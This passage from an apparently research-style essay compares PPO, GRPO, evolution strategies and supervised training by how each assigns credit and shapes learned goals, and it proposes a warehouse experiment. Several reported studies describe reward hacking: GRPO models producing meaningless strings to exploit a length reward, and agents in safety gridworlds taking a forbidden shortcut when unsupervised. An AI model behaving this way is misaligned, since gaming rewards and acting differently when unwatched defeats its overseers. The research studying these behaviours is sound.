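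Another possible explanation is *clipping*, PPO's limit on each change to the policy. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12 before its updates stop, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Clipping might therefore strengthen a model's existing habits even when the reward carries no information. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether this bias provides a useful learning signal. A comparison of goals should include a random-reward arm for each algorithm, because any shift in preferences there did not come from what the reward favored.

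### What each algorithm credits

Suppose an attempt consists of a written plan to find the oldest crate, a search of the shelves and a delivery that earns a reward of 1. PPO's critic estimates the chance of success at 0.4 before the plan, 0.9 after it and 0.8 after the search. If PPO credits each part with the change in the estimate, the plan gets +0.5, the search −0.1 and the delivery +0.2.

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and gives answer i the credit

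Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four attempts succeeds, every token in it gets a credit of +1.73 and every token in the others gets −0.58. If all four succeed, no token gets any credit. Imitating the model's own successful answers uses a simpler rule, which gives each token a credit of 1 if its answer succeeded and 0 if it failed.

An *evolution strategy* (ES) assigns no credit to tokens. It makes N copies of the model, adds small random noise εᵢ to all the weights of each copy, and scores the copies. It then updates the weights θ by

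θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

where α is the learning rate and Zᵢ is a copy's score after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose there are two copies, with noise of +1 and −0.5 on some weight and scores of 0.8 and 0.4. Their Z values are +1 and −1, so the weight changes by 0.75α.

| Algorithm | Credit within one attempt | How credit reaches the weights |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Differs from token to token | Backpropagation |
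| GRPO | Equal for all tokens, positive or negative | Backpropagation |
| Imitation of own successes | Equal for all tokens, never negative | Backpropagation |
| Evolution strategy | None | Directly, through the noise on each weight |

These differences matter for Turner's example of the diner, in which credit goes to whatever the learner was thinking. A language model writes down some of its reasoning. If a successful attempt includes the sentence "this crate will earn the most points", GRPO and imitation make that sentence more likely, along with the rest of the attempt. PPO makes the sentence more likely only if the critic's estimate rises after it.

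The four algorithms can have different targets even when they are given the same score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes PPO and GRPO as maximising the same expected reward, but many versions add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Variants of GRPO also differ in how they adjust for answer length, as *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) notes. An ES maximises the average score of many slightly altered copies of the model, so it avoids solutions that small changes to the weights would spoil.

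### Why human examples are a different target

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that someone wrote. If the person who wrote the warehouse examples always mentioned weight, the model would learn to look for weight, even though the reward accepts either plan. Such examples favor one plan, so a supervised arm does not receive the same information as an arm trained on the reward.

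Shenfeld and colleagues showed this with a small task. A network saw a handwritten digit and succeeded if it named any digit of the same parity, so 2 was a correct answer to a picture of an 8. Any correct digit earned the reward, but the supervised labels came from one arbitrary choice among the correct digits. The supervised network forgot more of an earlier task than the rewarded one. But when the researchers chose labels that kept the supervised network as close as possible to its starting point, it forgot less than the rewarded one. A supervised network trained on the rewarded network's outputs matched the rewarded network. The choice of labels therefore explains the difference better than the supervised update does.

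The same problem affects the best-known comparison of the two methods. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B to make 24 from the values of four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With cards described in text, success under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with PPO but fell to 3.4% with supervised training. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used left and right. Accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with PPO but fell to 1.3% with supervised training.

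Marking the answers again with a king counted as 10 would show whether the models that failed were competently following the old rule, which the scores alone do not show. The PPO arm also began with supervised training. A later study of models that handle images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), attributes the gap between the two methods to the training data and tries to close it by filtering the supervised examples.

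Training a model to imitate its own successful answers counts as an identical-reward arm, because the reward decides which answers the model imitates. Shenfeld and colleagues compared this method with GRPO on chemistry questions, using Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. Both methods learned the task with little forgetting and stayed close to the starting model. Two methods that learned from answers from other sources moved further from the starting model and forgot more, although one of them, like GRPO, also learned from wrong answers. This is evidence that algorithms with the same reward forget similar amounts, but it doesn't show whether they acquire the same goal.

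### Evolution strategies and GRPO

The most suggestive result for learned goals comes from Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer briefly, with the reward

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

If the prompt asks for a primary colour and the reference answer is "Red", any three characters earn the maximum reward, so a correct short answer earns no more than any other text of the same length. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, or a very small one, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with the ES never did this, even though the ES had no such penalty.

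Qiu and colleagues suggest that GRPO is more likely to find a bad token because it samples at every step, while an ES filters out a trick that works only for one exact set of weights. But they ran each setting only four times and left the models that exploited the reward out of their averages. If two of four GRPO runs had produced nonsense and none of four ES runs had, Fisher's exact test would give p ≈ 0.43.

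The two algorithms also generated answers differently. The ES copies always took the most probable token, while GRPO sampled. If a model assigns 60% probability to the correct one-token answer, it gets full reward under the ES and 60% of it on average under GRPO. A fair comparison would have the ES copies sample too.

Another study did not reproduce their scores. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, ES beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models they tried. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, ES scored 37.3% and the best GRPO setting scored 14.8%. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same model and task and got 53.0% for ES and 56.4% for GRPO. GRPO's score differed by over 40 points between the two studies, far more than the gap between the algorithms in either. Abdi and colleagues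 suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation may explain the discrepancy.

They also found that GRPO did better in seven of eight combinations of model and task. As a Qwen model continued to train on Countdown with ES, its accuracy on an older test of common sense fell by about 10% from its best level, while the accuracy of the model trained with GRPO stayed stable. This second result covers one model and one test of earlier skills.

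Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, ran a cleaner comparison, with no penalty for leaving the starting model in either arm. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks. After 100 steps of ES on Countdown, accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 74.5% for GRPO, but the ES had moved the weights 87 times as far. Most of that movement was chance. For a model with d weights, pure random drift over T steps would produce a distance of

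α √(dT/N)

With the experiment's α of 0.00075, N of 30 and roughly 4 billion weights, the predicted distance is about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00.

As with the local plasticity rules, weight changes that don't affect the score could still change the goal. In ES these changes are random, so models from two runs might come to prefer different features for reasons unrelated to the task. Adding random noise of the same size to the weights of a GRPO model would show how much such drift changes the model's choices.

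After training on all four tasks in turn, the ES version of the model lost 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge and gained 2.2 on a test of following instructions, while the GRPO version gained 0.8 on the first and lost 1.3 on the second. ES also changed the model's answers on other tasks more, relative to the change on the task in training. This ratio was 0.53 ± 0.41 for ES and 0.23 ± 0.11 for GRPO, so the ES result varied greatly across the three seeds.

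How much a model's weights change is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit task and 71% in language models, while weight changes accounted for much less. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that nobody has established either measure as a general predictor.

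Hoy and colleagues and Abdi and colleagues both report that GRPO left most weights almost unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute such findings to bfloat16, a number format too coarse to record small changes. The same training in a finer format performed equally well and changed weights throughout the network.

### Comparisons closer to values and goals

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured the opinions that models express. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They compared PPO with DPO and SimPO, which learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on the same pairs raised the probability of supporting immigration by 0.11 with PPO, 0.02 with DPO and 0.18 with SimPO. DPO raised the probability of opposing it more, by 0.10.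 The algorithms also led to different values when the training data was artificial and built to contrast values more strongly.

The algorithms used identical data but optimised different targets. PPO first trains a separate model to predict the preferences and then penalises distance from the starting model. DPO builds that distance into its own measure of reward, while SimPO ignores it and adjusts for response length. An opinion the model expresses is also weaker evidence of a goal than an outcome it works towards over several steps.

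In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested credit assignment more directly by training Qwen2.5 models on text versions of the AI safety gridworlds. They compared GRPO with GiGPO, which can credit individual steps because it also compares actions taken from the same state. In a task with a forbidden shortcut, both algorithms learned to take it when no supervisor was present. In another task, both learned to walk into water, which ended the episode early and avoided further step penalties.

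The researchers conclude that the models settled on these strategies before trying the better ones, so finer credit assignment had no examples of the better strategies to reinforce. The shortcut also earned more reward than the safe route, so the task did not test how the algorithms choose between strategies that earn equal reward.

| Comparison | Was the reward the same? | What the study measured |
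|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, brevity | Yes, in the runs without a penalty, but with different ways of choosing tokens | Reward, distance from the start and exploitation of the reward |
| Abdi and colleagues | The same tasks, with separate implementations | Scores and loss of an earlier skill |
| Hoy and colleagues | Yes | Scores, loss of earlier skills and changes in weights |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Yes for GRPO and imitation of own successes, no for the other arms | Scores and loss of earlier skills |
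| Chu and colleagues | No | Scores under changed rules |
| Bhatia and colleagues | The same preferences, but different targets | Expressed opinions |
| Çağatan and Zhao, GRPO and GiGPO | Yes | Behaviour where one strategy earned more |

### A feasible experiment

None of these comparisons combined a tied reward with a conflict test in a new setting. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the right task but studies only GRPO. The researchers trained a model on 500 factual questions, which call for web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which call for a Python program. They attached a meaningless tag to every factual question, so the tag and the need to search always occurred together. They then put the tag on mathematics questions. When the tag resembled a web-index label, the model searched on 40.1% of school mathematics problems, compared with 0.9% of the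 same problems without the tag.

The effect depended heavily on what the tag meant. Tags that suggested computer code raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points when attached to the same factual questions. A tag did not raise needless searching when the model failed to learn the task it accompanied. An experimenter should therefore choose features with similar associations and confirm that every arm learns the task.

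The warehouse would suit this purpose, because neither age nor weight has an obvious link to being rewarded. The experimenter would first measure how often one small open model already chooses the oldest or the heaviest crate when they differ. The experimenter could then use practice examples to create two versions of the model, one that favours the oldest crate over the heaviest by 75:25 and one with the reverse preference. Both versions would need to succeed in perhaps 40% of attempts, since a model learns nothing from GRPO or imitation on a task it never solves.

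Each version would then train with PPO, GRPO, imitation of its own successes and an evolution strategy. All arms would use the same prompts, reward of 1 or 0 and sampling method, and a number format precise enough to record small updates. None would have an entropy bonus or a penalty for diverging from the starting model. The random-reward arms and the GRPO models with added noise would serve as controls.

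The experimenter would save checkpoints and compare those with equal success on new warehouse tasks and equal KL divergence from the starting model on those tasks. Matching on KL divergence can hide part of the effect. If the models write down their plans, a model with a 96:4 split between age and weight has a divergence of about 1.08 from the original, compared with 0.92 for one with a 75:25 split. Excluding models with higher divergence would remove those whose preferences had changed most. The experimenter should report the results with and without matching on divergence.

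The conflict tests would move to a library, a harbour and a museum, where the oldest object is light and the heaviest is new. The objects would be listed in random order so that a habit of choosing the first one isn't mistaken for a preference. The main measure would be the share of deliveries in which the model delivered the oldest object, with deliveries of any other object counted separately. The model's written plan would be secondary evidence, since the model might write about age but deliver the heaviest object. The calculations for maze agents give a first estimate of the number of runs needed, but a pilot should measure how much results vary between runs that start from the same model.

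Using two starting models, one leaning towards age and the other towards weight, would help explain any gap between the arms. If GRPO strengthened both leanings, it would be amplifying whatever the model already favoured. If it moved both models towards age while imitation left their leanings unchanged, the two algorithms would differ in which feature they favour.
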